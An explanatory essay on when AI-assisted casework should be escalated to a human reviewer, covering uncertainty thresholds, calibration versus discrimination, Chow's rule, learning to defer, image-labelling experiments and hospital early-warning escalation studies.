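# Escalating to a human when the model is uncertain, rather than when a person asks for help

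## Two ways for a case to reach a human reviewer

Many organisations now handle cases with an AI system that proposes an answer and a person who acts on it. Most cases go no further, but some ought to go to someone with more skill or authority, such as a supervisor or a senior doctor. Escalation means passing a case, while it is still open, to a human who can decide it, called the reviewer. Designers can make escalation depend on the person using the AI system noticing that a case is beyond them, or they can make it automatic, based on a measurement of how likely the AI system is to be wrong.

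Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice on law, debt and benefits in England and Wales. Its trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when they met a complex case, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. The network then introduced Caddy, an AI assistant that searches official guidance and drafts an answer to the adviser's question.

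Suppose a client asks a trainee whether her housing support will stop if her partner moves in, and the assistant drafts a fluent answer. Under the old rule, the trainee reads the draft and messages the supervisor if she thinks the case is beyond her. If the draft leaves out an exception she has never heard of, nothing on her screen prompts her to send that message. Now suppose the software estimates each draft's chance of being right and puts every draft below 90% in the supervisor's queue. The trainee can't pass such a draft on until the supervisor approves it, so it gets reviewed even if she suspects nothing. But review now depends on the estimate, so a faulty draft scored at 97% goes to the client without the supervisor seeing it.

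The old rule is a self-assessment trigger, under which a case reaches a reviewer only if the person handling it judges that they need help. The scoring rule is an uncertainty trigger, which escalates a case automatically when a measure of the model's uncertainty passes a set threshold. A risk trigger escalates a case because harm looks likely or severe, however sure the model is. For instance, a supervisor might see every question from a client who faces eviction tomorrow.

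At first, Caddy sent every draft to a supervisor, who approved or rejected it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Supervisors in a six-office pilot approved 80% of the drafts, and *Caddy*, a project page from the British government's AI unit, also reports that 80% needed no revision. About four in five of these reviews were therefore false escalations, meaning cases that would have come out right without a reviewer. Some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves rather than wait, and Stanford Law School reports that the charity was exploring this for experienced staff. A later page from the same unit, *Building better frontline services*, describes Caddy as live in more than 40 offices and routing answers to a human "when needed".

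Escalating fewer cases saves reviews but lets some errors through. A missed escalation is a case that wasn't sent to a reviewer even though the model's answer was wrong and a reviewer could have corrected it. There are no missed escalations if every case is reviewed, and no false escalations if none are. Any rule in between produces some of both, and how many depends mainly on the score used to decide which cases to escalate.

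### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often report it as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

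Two assistants can both be perfectly calibrated even if only one has confidence scores that are useful for escalation. Suppose assistants A and B each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation, because a threshold above 80% sends all 100 drafts to the supervisor and a threshold below 80% sends none. Its AUROC is 0.5. B assigns 95% confidence to 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% to the other 20, of which 4 are right. B is also perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor who reviews only its 20 low-confidence drafts sees 16 of its 20 errors. Its AUROC is 0.875.

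The reverse fault also occurs. For example, an assistant might report 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one. Its scores rank the answers perfectly, but with the threshold at 90%, no case would reach the supervisor. This is fairly easy to fix by comparing the scores with past outcomes and moving the threshold to 98.5%, although moving the threshold wouldn't help assistant A.

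Real scores can come close to A's. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that predict when an open-weight language model will run into conflicts over time in its stored knowledge. The probes had excellent calibration, with an average gap of under two percentage points between predicted and actual frequency, but their AUROC ranged from only 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Because the conflicts were rare, a probe that gave every question the same low probability would look well calibrated without identifying which questions would produce a conflict.

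Uncertainty is a better guide to errors on factual questions in general, but using it to escalate would still send reviewers many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, collected published results and found that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong on 25% of questions. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or more, which is higher than they found reported for any method on such tasks. If the withheld answers went to a reviewer instead, about half of the model's correct answers would be escalated unnecessarily at an AUROC of 0.71.

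Two agents can be almost equally accurate but need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether kidney injury followed a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the agent and clinician together to reach 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. GPT-5.4 was wrong on only 27.2% of cases, so at least 12 in every 100 would have gone to a clinician even though the agent was right. A hospital that compared the two agents only on accuracy would miss that its clinicians would have about a third more cases to review with GPT-5.4.

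### When a review is worth its cost

Where to put the threshold depends on the loss from an error, *L*, and the burden of a review, *c*, both measured in money or any other unit the organisation is willing to use for both. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer to a case is wrong, and *h* the chance that the reviewer would get the same case wrong.

If the model's answer stands, the expected cost is *pL*. If the case goes up, the organisation pays *c* for certain and still suffers an error with probability *h*, so the expected cost is *c* + *hL*. Escalation is cheaper when *pL* is greater than *c* + *hL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule:

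*p* > *c*/*L* + *h*

The ratio *c*/*L* expresses the burden of a review as an equivalent number of errors, and *h* is added because the reviewer will not fix everything. *c* includes the reviewer's time and the client's wait. It also rises with alert fatigue, the decline in attention after many mostly needless alerts or prompts.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same inequality for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one, which takes the reviewer's place. Shaikh also considers handovers midway through a task. The effort of the remaining work favours handing over early, while waiting gives more evidence about whether the task is going well. The main danger is the "confidently wrong" case, where the true *p* is high but the estimate of it is low. Such a case falls below any threshold, so Shaikh argues that improving the estimate helps more than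 devising a cleverer rule. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same comparison of expected losses to the choices that language models make for themselves.

If the reviewer never errs, *h* is zero and the rule becomes *p* > *c*/*L*. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), a paper about pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. The threshold depends only on *c* and *L*, so improving the model reduces the number of cases above the threshold but does not move it. When there are only two possible answers, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so the rule escalates no cases once *c* reaches half of *L*.

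Chow's rule assumes that *p* is known, but in practice it has to be estimated. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two situations in which *p* is high. The case may be ambiguous, so that the model cannot tell the possible answers apart, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A confidence score computed from the model's output works for ambiguous cases if the score is good. For unfamiliar cases, designers can add a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the model makes a prediction. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates of *p* contain errors. It proposed a different threshold for each class of answer and reported gains on remote-sensing images.

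For example, suppose an error costs 200, a review costs 10, and the reviewer is wrong on 5% of cases. The threshold for review is then 10/200 + 0.05, or 10%. Suppose also that of 1,000 cases, 700 carry a 2% risk of error, 200 carry 8% and 100 carry 40%. Without review, the model would make 14 errors in the first group, 16 in the second and 40 in the third.

| Cases escalated | Errors that remain | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
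|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 14,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| The 100 at 40% risk | 35 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| The 300 at 8% risk or more | 29 | 5,800 | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Escalating only the 100 riskiest cases is cheapest, as the 10% threshold implies, but it does not leave the fewest errors. Adding the middle group would prevent six more errors, worth 1,200, but the extra reviews would cost 2,000. An organisation that thinks preventing those six errors is worth the money is in effect setting *L* above 200, and it should use the higher figure in the rule. Reviewing everything costs the most and leaves 50 errors, compared with 29 when only the riskiest and middle groups are reviewed, because on the 700 easy cases reviewers err 5% of the time and the model errs 2% of the time.

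Even under the lowest-cost policy, most escalations are unnecessary. Of the 100 cases escalated, the model had 60 right, so those 60 are false escalations. Of the 900 not escalated, the model got 30 wrong. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's, a reviewer would have corrected 95% of those 30, which makes about 28 or 29 missed escalations. A supervisor may therefore see mostly needless escalations, and a client may receive a wrong answer, even when the threshold is set optimally.

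The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. With an infallible reviewer it drops to 5%, and the middle group is escalated too. If an error costs 2,000, the threshold is 5.5%, with the same result. If an error costs only 20, the threshold is 55%, and even the cases at 40% risk stay with the model. A risk trigger fits into this arithmetic as a rule for cases with a very large *L*. However large *L* becomes, the threshold never falls below *h*, so on this reckoning severity is a reason to call a reviewer only if the reviewer is better at the case than the model.

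### Handing over to someone who may do no better

The example gave the reviewer the same 5% error rate on every case, but real reviewers find some cases harder than others, often the same ones the model finds hard. Written as *p* − *h* > *c*/*L*, the rule compares the model's error rate with the reviewer's on the same case, so the model's uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide whether to escalate. With the costs still at 200 and 10, the gap has to exceed 5 points. A blurred photograph on which the model has a 40% chance of error and the reviewer 38% should stay with the model, because review would lower the chance of error by only 2 points. A clear question about a local rule, with the model at 12% and the reviewer at 1%, should go to the reviewer, even though the model is less uncertain about it than about the photograph.

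*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) named this idea "learning to defer". The system is trained to hand over a case when the human is likely to do better on it, not merely when the model is unsure. The paper proves that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty to every case handed over, is equivalent to learning to defer when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every example. Its example is a model that looks for melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. A rule based on uncertainty sends all suspected cases of that kind to the doctor, which harms patients if the doctor is even worse at recognising them. When the doctor knows an illness well or can order further tests, the system should hand over cases more readily than the model's uncertainty alone would suggest.

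Escalating the uncertain cases often works anyway, because the reviewer frequently has information that the model lacks. A supervisor at Citizens Advice, for example, can have the trainee ask the client another question, which lowers *h* on the cases where *p* is high. Whether it falls far enough is an empirical question. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) concludes from work on medical AI that good automation depends on estimating both the algorithm's error and the human's for each case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) formulates the rule so that the system defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking.

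Training a system to follow this rule is difficult because standard methods cannot directly minimise the number of errors that the classifier and expert make together. Researchers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, leads to the same decisions as the true optimum. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the natural extension of the Madras loss to many classes is not consistent. They also tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert that was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. The system learned never to defer. During training, the classifier's loss fell towards zero while the expert's did not change, so deferring never appeared worthwhile,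 even though the classifier still made errors on new photographs.

The other obvious method is to train the model alone, train a second model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and send a case to the reviewer when the second model's confidence is higher than the first's. This method is consistent, but it can do poorly when the model is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups, where the reviewer is perfect on the larger group and the model can only draw a straight boundary between answers. When the model is trained alone, its boundary is fitted to both groups and doesn't separate the answers in either. It would do better to learn only the smaller group, since the reviewer can handle the larger one.

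Their remedy is to add "defer" to the ordinary classes and train the model on all of them with a single loss that they prove consistent. Over 200 trials on artificial data of the two-group kind, a version of this loss beat the comparison of confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10 with only 2,000 training images, the joint system reached 70.1% against 62.3%. But the two methods performed about equally in a test on tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither.

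That test also showed that a classifier and a reviewer can treat people less equally together than either would alone. The authors compared how often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups. When the comparison of confidences decided who handled each tweet, the gap was 0.449.

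Later work, which *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites at length, extended the method to several experts and to models already trained by someone else. Learning to defer is harder to apply than Chow's rule because it needs more data. Besides a decent estimate of *p* and two costs, which Chow's rule also needs, it requires a record of reviewers' decisions on many cases, along with the correct answers. Organisations seldom have reviewers decide cases that nobody escalated. A single average figure for *h*, as in the 1,000-case example, is a crude substitute for that record, but it is better than the zero implied by a plain uncertainty threshold.

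A self-assessment trigger leaves this comparison to the person handling the case, who makes it in a few seconds and without figures. When the trigger fails, the record shows only that nobody escalated the case, not why. The person may not have known they were wrong, may have known or suspected it and still not asked for help, or may have stopped paying attention.

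## An image-labelling experiment that let either side hand over

People may fail to ask for help because they don't know they are wrong or because they are reluctant to ask. Researchers can separate the two causes by making the request free, private and instant. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) did this with a picture-labelling task in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. A worker who doubted an answer could pass the picture to an AI with one click. They also worked out what would happen if the AI passed pictures to the worker instead.

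The experiment used 100 pictures of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. For each picture, the worker chose one of ten labels, each shown with 13 example pictures. The 449 workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned 50 cents plus five cents for every picture they labelled correctly. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, a neural network whose score for each label serves as an estimate of the chance that it is right.

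One group of workers labelled every picture alone. Another group could press a button to hand a picture to the AI. These workers knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned the same pay for a correct answer whether they or the AI gave it. For the AI-led arrangement, each worker in a separate group was paired with the AI. The AI kept a picture if its highest score was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the worker's answer counted.

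| Arrangement | Workers | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy of any worker or pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 149 | 71.7% | 31% |
| AI alone | – | 77.0% | – |
| Person may hand over to the AI | 154 | 74.0% | 25% |
| AI hands over to the person | 146 | 87.0% | 71% |
| Best possible division of the pictures | – | 89.9% | – |

The button raised accuracy by 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), and people who had it still did worse than the AI alone. They would have gained three points on average by handing all 100 pictures to the AI. The AI-led arrangement did far better, and only three of its 146 pairs scored below the AI alone.

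In the best possible division, a picture counts as right if either side would have labelled it correctly. The 89.9% therefore implies that people would have correctly labelled a little over half of the 23 pictures the AI got wrong, and the AI nearly two-thirds of the pictures people got wrong. Either side could have reached 89.9% by handing over exactly its own errors, but only the AI came close.

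### Which pictures people handed over

The open working version of the paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, breaks the result down by picture. It measures a picture's difficulty by the share of people working alone who labelled it correctly, and compares that with how often workers with the button handed it over.

On the 59 easier pictures, which at least 70% of people got right, workers handed over more often as the pictures got harder. The fitted line falls from about 18% handed over for a picture that 70% of people could label to about 2% for one that everybody could. On the 41 harder pictures the line is flat, and workers handed over between 17% and 19% whether two people in three could label the picture or only one in five.

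With only 41 pictures, the estimate does not rule out a mild slope. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is −0.18 to 0.24, compared with a slope of −0.54 on the easier pictures. Handovers may have responded to difficulty a little, but at most about a third as strongly as on the easier pictures.

The authors considered three explanations. Workers might have lacked a good rule for handing over, been unwilling to use the AI, or misjudged which pictures they could label. To tell these apart, the authors ran a second experiment with 453 new workers. Everyone now rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. One group chose when to hand over, another was advised to hand over any picture rated below 4, and for the third, the software handed over those pictures automatically.

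The handover rate rose from 13% to 34% with the advice, and also to 34% under the automatic rule. Accuracy rose much less, from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and to 77.5% under the automatic rule. Only the automatic rule's 2.7-point gain was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048). Neither group did measurably better than the AI working alone.

Workers followed a good rule, and in all three groups they were more likely to lose or give up the pictures they felt less sure about. This was not enough, because their certainty was a poor guide to difficulty among the harder pictures. In the freely choosing group, average certainty on the easier pictures rose from about 2.9 to 3.9 as the share of people who could label the picture rose from 70% to 100%. On the harder pictures, it stayed between 2.8 and 2.9 even as that share rose from one in five to two in three.

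### How much the workers knew about their own answers

Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability metaknowledge, or knowledge of what one knows. The workers had some of it, since their accuracy rose with their certainty. On the pictures that the freely choosing group kept, accuracy was 43% at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. Blind guessing among ten labels would give only 10%, so workers knew a good deal even when they called their answers uncertain. But workers who felt certain were still wrong about one time in eight, and no rule based on certainty would hand those pictures over. These figures also exclude the pictures that workers had already given to the AI.

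Taken at face value, the figures support the advice. The AI was right 77% of the time. Workers did worse than that at certainty 3 and better at certainty 4, so the threshold for handing over was sensible. The advice may have helped so little partly because the AI also struggled with the pictures people doubted. Under the automatic rule, workers kept about two-thirds of the pictures, and overall accuracy was 77.5%. If workers were right on 87% of the pictures they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the ones it received. If they were right on only 80%, the AI's figure was about 73%. The researchers suspect that some workers in this group claimed to be certain in order to keep their pictures, which would make the second calculation more realistic.

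The rule in the previous section compares both parties' chances of error on the same case. A worker's certainty indicates only the worker's own chance of error, and barely indicates even that on hard pictures. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who cannot tell certain cases apart and so must treat them as one category. She compares her own expected performance across the category with the machine's, then hands over all the cases in it or none.

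Suppose a worker cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of blurred dog picture. On the first kind, she is right 90% of the time and the AI 60%. On the second, she is right 30% of the time and the AI 80%. Across both, she averages 60% and the AI 70%, so her best choice is to hand over everything, which gives 70% accuracy. If she could tell the two kinds apart, she would keep the first, hand over the second and reach 85%. She loses those 15 points even though her reasoning is sound, and neither advice nor effort would recover them.

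### Feedback and blurred pictures

The working paper reports two further experiments from early 2021. In one, about half of 289 workers saw the correct label after every picture, alongside their own answer and the AI's. This feedback made almost no difference. Workers who received it got 54.4% of pictures right and handed over 12.4%, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for those who didn't.

This is weak evidence that feedback fails. Accuracy was some 20 points lower than in the earlier experiments, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to careless work on the site during the pandemic, and careless workers may not have read the feedback. The result also casts doubt on the claim that people were willing to use the AI. The median worker in each group handed over one picture in 100. The AI was right on 77%, so most workers would have done much better by handing over everything, and those with feedback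 could see that the AI scored higher than they did. Confusion about which pictures were hard cannot explain why they handed over so few. They overrated themselves on pictures in general, disliked using the AI, or did not care.

The other experiment tested whether the AI's score would still work on pictures unlike those in its training data. The authors lowered the resolution of all 100 pictures. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, while people working alone got 48.1% right and people with the button got 51.2%. The authors then simulated the AI-led arrangement, which was more accurate than both the AI and the people at every threshold below 0.95 and reached about 63% at the best threshold, 0.50. They found the best threshold by trying the whole range on the results, but the arrangement's advantage does not depend on that choice, because it held across such a wide range of thresholds.

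That matters because the paper's direct evidence for the AI's self-knowledge is limited. On the original pictures, the AI's average score was 0.769 and it got 77 right. It was well calibrated overall, but, as with assistant A in the previous section, this doesn't show that its scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The 87% result is better evidence of that, as is accuracy staying above 84% for any threshold between 0.65 and 0.81.

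### From a button to a supervisor

Fügener and colleagues only simulated the AI-led arrangement. Workers labelled all 100 pictures, and the researchers decided afterwards which answers counted. No worker faced a queue made up entirely of hard pictures or knew that the AI had handed over the one in front of them. Fügener and colleagues expect people to find a queue of only hard pictures more stimulating because the dull ones are gone, but it could equally be more tiring.

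The humans and the AI were also close in skill, and each had knowledge the other lacked. People have less to add when the AI calling on them is far better at the task, as in some tests with human raters.

Clicking a button also differs from calling a supervisor. The click carried no penalty and nobody saw it, so fear of looking foolish cannot explain the poor choices. In an office, that fear would be an additional problem. On the other hand, a supervisor usually knows much more than the person asking, which makes even badly chosen requests useful. If the recipient had been right on 95% of pictures, workers who handed over a third of their pictures at random would have gained nearly eight points. The actual gain of two or three points reflects poor selection and a recipient who was only slightly better, so it is a poor guide to how much a trainee gains from asking an expert. The flat line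 on the hard pictures applies more widely, because it concerns what people can tell about their own answers, whoever receives the case.

### Doctors on easy and hard diagnoses

Trained professionals might know their limits better than people paid five cents a picture to label dogs. Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 118 general internists in the United States. Meyer and Singh discuss the study on *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's medical institutions. Each physician diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. One of the harder cases described a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue and painful shoulders but no swollen joints. The physicians received the information in stages, from the patient's history to the test results. Before the final stage, they listed any further help they wanted, such as tests,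 reference works or a second opinion.

The physicians got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones, so it fell by less than one point while accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points. Physicians with higher confidence asked for fewer tests. Singh told CRICO that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out". That slightly overstates this, because the physicians did ask for more reference material on the harder cases. They had noticed some difficulty, but looking up a disease is not the same as calling a colleague who might disagree.

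Other studies of clinicians find a similar mismatch. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both on the 60 cases they solved and on the 51 they got wrong. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports average confidence of 7.2 on a case that 70% of participants diagnosed correctly and 6.3 on one that only 35% got right.

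Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found more self-knowledge, but it didn't carry over into requests for help. They gave eight written cases to 117 hospital doctors in training in the Netherlands and the United States. On a 100-point scale, the doctors were about 12 points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. Yet they wanted extra resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. Used as a self-assessment trigger, these requests would have missed about a third of the errors and produced a false escalation on more than half of the correct diagnoses, which is only slightly better than asking for help at random in 63% of cases.

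None of these studies compared experts with untrained people on the same cases, so they can't show whether training improves self-knowledge, but they do show that large gaps remain after training. The gap in the Meyer study is probably wider than it would be in a clinic, because two of its four cases were chosen to be hard, and cases that 94% of doctors misdiagnose are rare in practice. Meyer suspects that a lack of feedback causes the gap. A doctor may send a patient home and never hear what happened, whereas weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right.

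### When the AI has already answered

In the picture experiments, workers decided whether to hand over without seeing the AI's answer, whereas the trainee at Citizens Advice reads a finished draft first. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, argues that working with AI removes a useful clue to the quality of the work. Poor work done without tools tends to look poor even to the person who did it, but a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, because part of the competence lies in the system.

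*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of how using AI affects self-assessment. In its first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They scored 13.0 on average and thought they had scored 16.5. Their tendency to overrate themselves looked about twice as strong as that of an earlier sample of people who had worked without AI.

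The second study had its own comparison group and promised a small bonus for accurate self-estimates. People with ChatGPT scored 13.3 and guessed 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points, so AI users no longer showed a larger bias. This comparison doesn't support the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which Aalto University gave its press release for the published article.

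AI also didn't change how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUROC of their confidence was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. Both are below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona, Geva and Matias found typical of language models on factual questions, although the tasks differ. But AI did change people's level of confidence, which averaged 83 out of 100 on wrong answers with ChatGPT and 73 without. People with AI made fewer errors, but if they had followed a rule such as "ask when you are less than 80% sure", they would probably have failed to ask about a larger share of those errors.

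ChatGPT was right on about two-thirds of those questions. Results are worse in experiments where the AI is deliberately wrong. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 1,372 people in their experiments solved short puzzles that tempt people into a wrong first answer. Some could consult an AI, and the researchers controlled whether its advice was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that accuracy was 46% without AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. Access to the AI raised people's confidence even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

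This is compatible with the unchanged gap in Fernandes's second study. If an AI raises people's confidence on every question and is usually right, their scores rise too, and the average gap between the two stays the same. The harm occurs on the minority of questions where the AI is wrong, which are the ones a reviewer needs to see.

People may also misjudge how much they have relied on the AI. In three studies with 2,691 participants, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (*The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026) found that people used AI for simple tasks more than they believed, and overestimated the time and effort it saved them. An adviser who sincerely reports having checked a draft herself may therefore be wrong.

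The closest match to a self-assessment trigger is an experiment in which people may decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five such experiments. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know", even though the advice was usually wrong. With no money at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Because most assistants are not usually wrong, the size of the effect may not carry over to a good one. When participants could gain or lose money on their answers, they regained some of their willingness to say "I don't know". The authors conclude that AI had changed people's willingness to suspend judgement, but not their ability to do so. If that is right, some people who fail to ask for help could have recognised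 their doubt if they had been given a reason to act on it.

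## Hospital staff who see warning signs and do not call

Hospital wards use an early warning score to identify patients in danger, so staff don't have to sense for themselves that a patient needs more help than they can give. Nurses and healthcare assistants measure each patient's vital signs every few hours, and they or the record software convert each measurement into points and add them up. When the total reaches a set level, hospital policy requires an urgent review, often by a rapid response team of doctors and nurses trained in intensive care. A high score doesn't trigger the review automatically, so a nurse or doctor still has to call for it.

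Hospitals in England use NEWS-2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which covers breathing rate, oxygen level, extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Each adds at most three points, and a total of five should prompt an urgent review. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute (two points), receives extra oxygen (two points) and has a pulse of 95 (one point) reaches five, although none of these readings is alarming alone. In some Australian hospitals, staff should instead call for help when any one vital sign crosses a limit. The limit it crosses determines whether they should call a senior nurse, the patient's own doctors or the emergency team.

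The team comes only if someone at the bedside agrees that the patient needs it, so in practice the score works as a self-assessment trigger, even though it looks like an automatic one.

### How often staff don't call

In *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients*, Considine, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) audited charts from 36 wards in four hospitals in Victoria, Australia. Each of the 10,383 audits covered one patient's chart for one day. In 83% of them, staff had recorded a full set of vital signs every eight hours, on colour-coded charts that showed which response each reading required. The charts showed no call to the ward doctors and senior nurses on 73.7% of the 2,403 patient-days with a lower-level trigger. They showed no call on 68.1% of the 273 days when a reading reached the level for the emergency team. Staff called for all four cardiac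 arrests.

How often staff did not call depended heavily on the sign. At the emergency level, the audit's counts imply that staff made no call on 78% of days with low blood pressure, 78% of days with low oxygen and 41% of days with a racing pulse. At the lower level, they made no call on 32% of days with a high temperature and 93% of days with reduced consciousness.

Considine and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with much lower rates at the emergency level. A snapshot audit found rates of 32% for low blood pressure and 36% for low oxygen. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues, 2015), which followed 206 patients at the Royal Adelaide Hospital through their whole stay, found 39% and 65%. Staff there could write on the chart in advance that a certain reading did not require a call, and the study excluded those cancelled triggers from the failure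 rate.

| Emergency-level sign | Times recorded | Cancelled in advance | Team called | No call | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure under 90 | 98 | 39 | 36 | 23 | 39% |
| Oxygen level under 90% | 65 | 31 | 12 | 22 | 65% |
| More than 30 breaths a minute | 41 | 20 | 12 | 9 | 43% |
| Systolic blood pressure over 200 | 41 | 12 | 16 | 13 | 45% |
| Pulse over 140 | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0% |

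If the cancelled triggers also counted as failures, the rates would be 63% for low blood pressure and 82% for low oxygen, much closer to the Victorian figures. A good part of the gap between published rates may therefore come from differences in what researchers count rather than in how staff behave.

The lowest calling rate comes from a respiratory unit in Nottingham, England. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 36,000 sets of observations taken on evenings, nights and weekends. A quarter scored five or more, and only 6.5% of those led to an urgent medical review. This figure counts every set of observations separately, so a patient who scored seven all night and saw a doctor once would add one review and several apparent failures.

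Not calling the response team is a missed escalation only if the patient needed something the team would have provided, and many patients didn't. Some people with chronic lung disease live with oxygen levels that would be alarming in anyone else. Other patients already have a treatment plan, or have reached the limit of what treatment can offer. In Adelaide, staff had cancelled at least one trigger for 71% of patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 31% of the rest. A nurse may also have phoned the patient's own doctor, which an audit of calls to the team can miss.

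Nurses also act without calling anyone. In Victoria, they recorded some action, such as adjusting the oxygen or taking a heart tracing, on 57% of the 186 emergency-level days without a call. On the other 80 days, the chart showed neither a call nor any nursing action. Nurses will have acted or called on some of those days without recording it, but probably not on all of them.

### Why they don't call

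The workers in the picture-labelling experiments often couldn't tell which pictures were hard for them. Ward staff have the danger marked on a chart, so something else must explain many of their failures to call for help. In *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, O’Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021) brought together 18 interview studies from seven countries, covering 599 staff, mainly nurses and doctors.

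Eight of the studies described hierarchy as a barrier. Some ward doctors regarded a call to the response team as bypassing them, and reprimanded nurses for bringing strangers to "their" patient. Seven studies reported fear of being told off or looking foolish. One Australian participant said, "I don't want to look like an idiot". In eight studies, the response team's conduct was a barrier. Team members had told callers that the call was unnecessary, belittled them or failed to come, and nurses who had been treated this way were less willing to call again. Nurses also held back because they had heard team members say how busy they were.

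Both overconfidence and self-doubt could stop staff from calling. In five studies, staff trusted their own judgement over the score, or thought they could look after their patient better than the team. In three, they doubted themselves and wondered if they were overreacting. In eight studies, patients whose normal readings lay outside the standard limits constantly triggered the score. Staff seldom adjusted the limits for these patients, and some ignored the score.

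Interviews can show that these reasons exist, but not how many calls each one prevents. Two of the 18 studies also drew on the same interviews and overlapping observations, so the evidence is a little thinner than 18 separate studies would provide. Still, the reasons fit the cost rule from the first section. A nurse who expects a scolding has a personal reason not to call that the hospital never sees, so the nurse's threshold for calling is higher than the hospital would want, and every sharp reply to a needless call raises it further.

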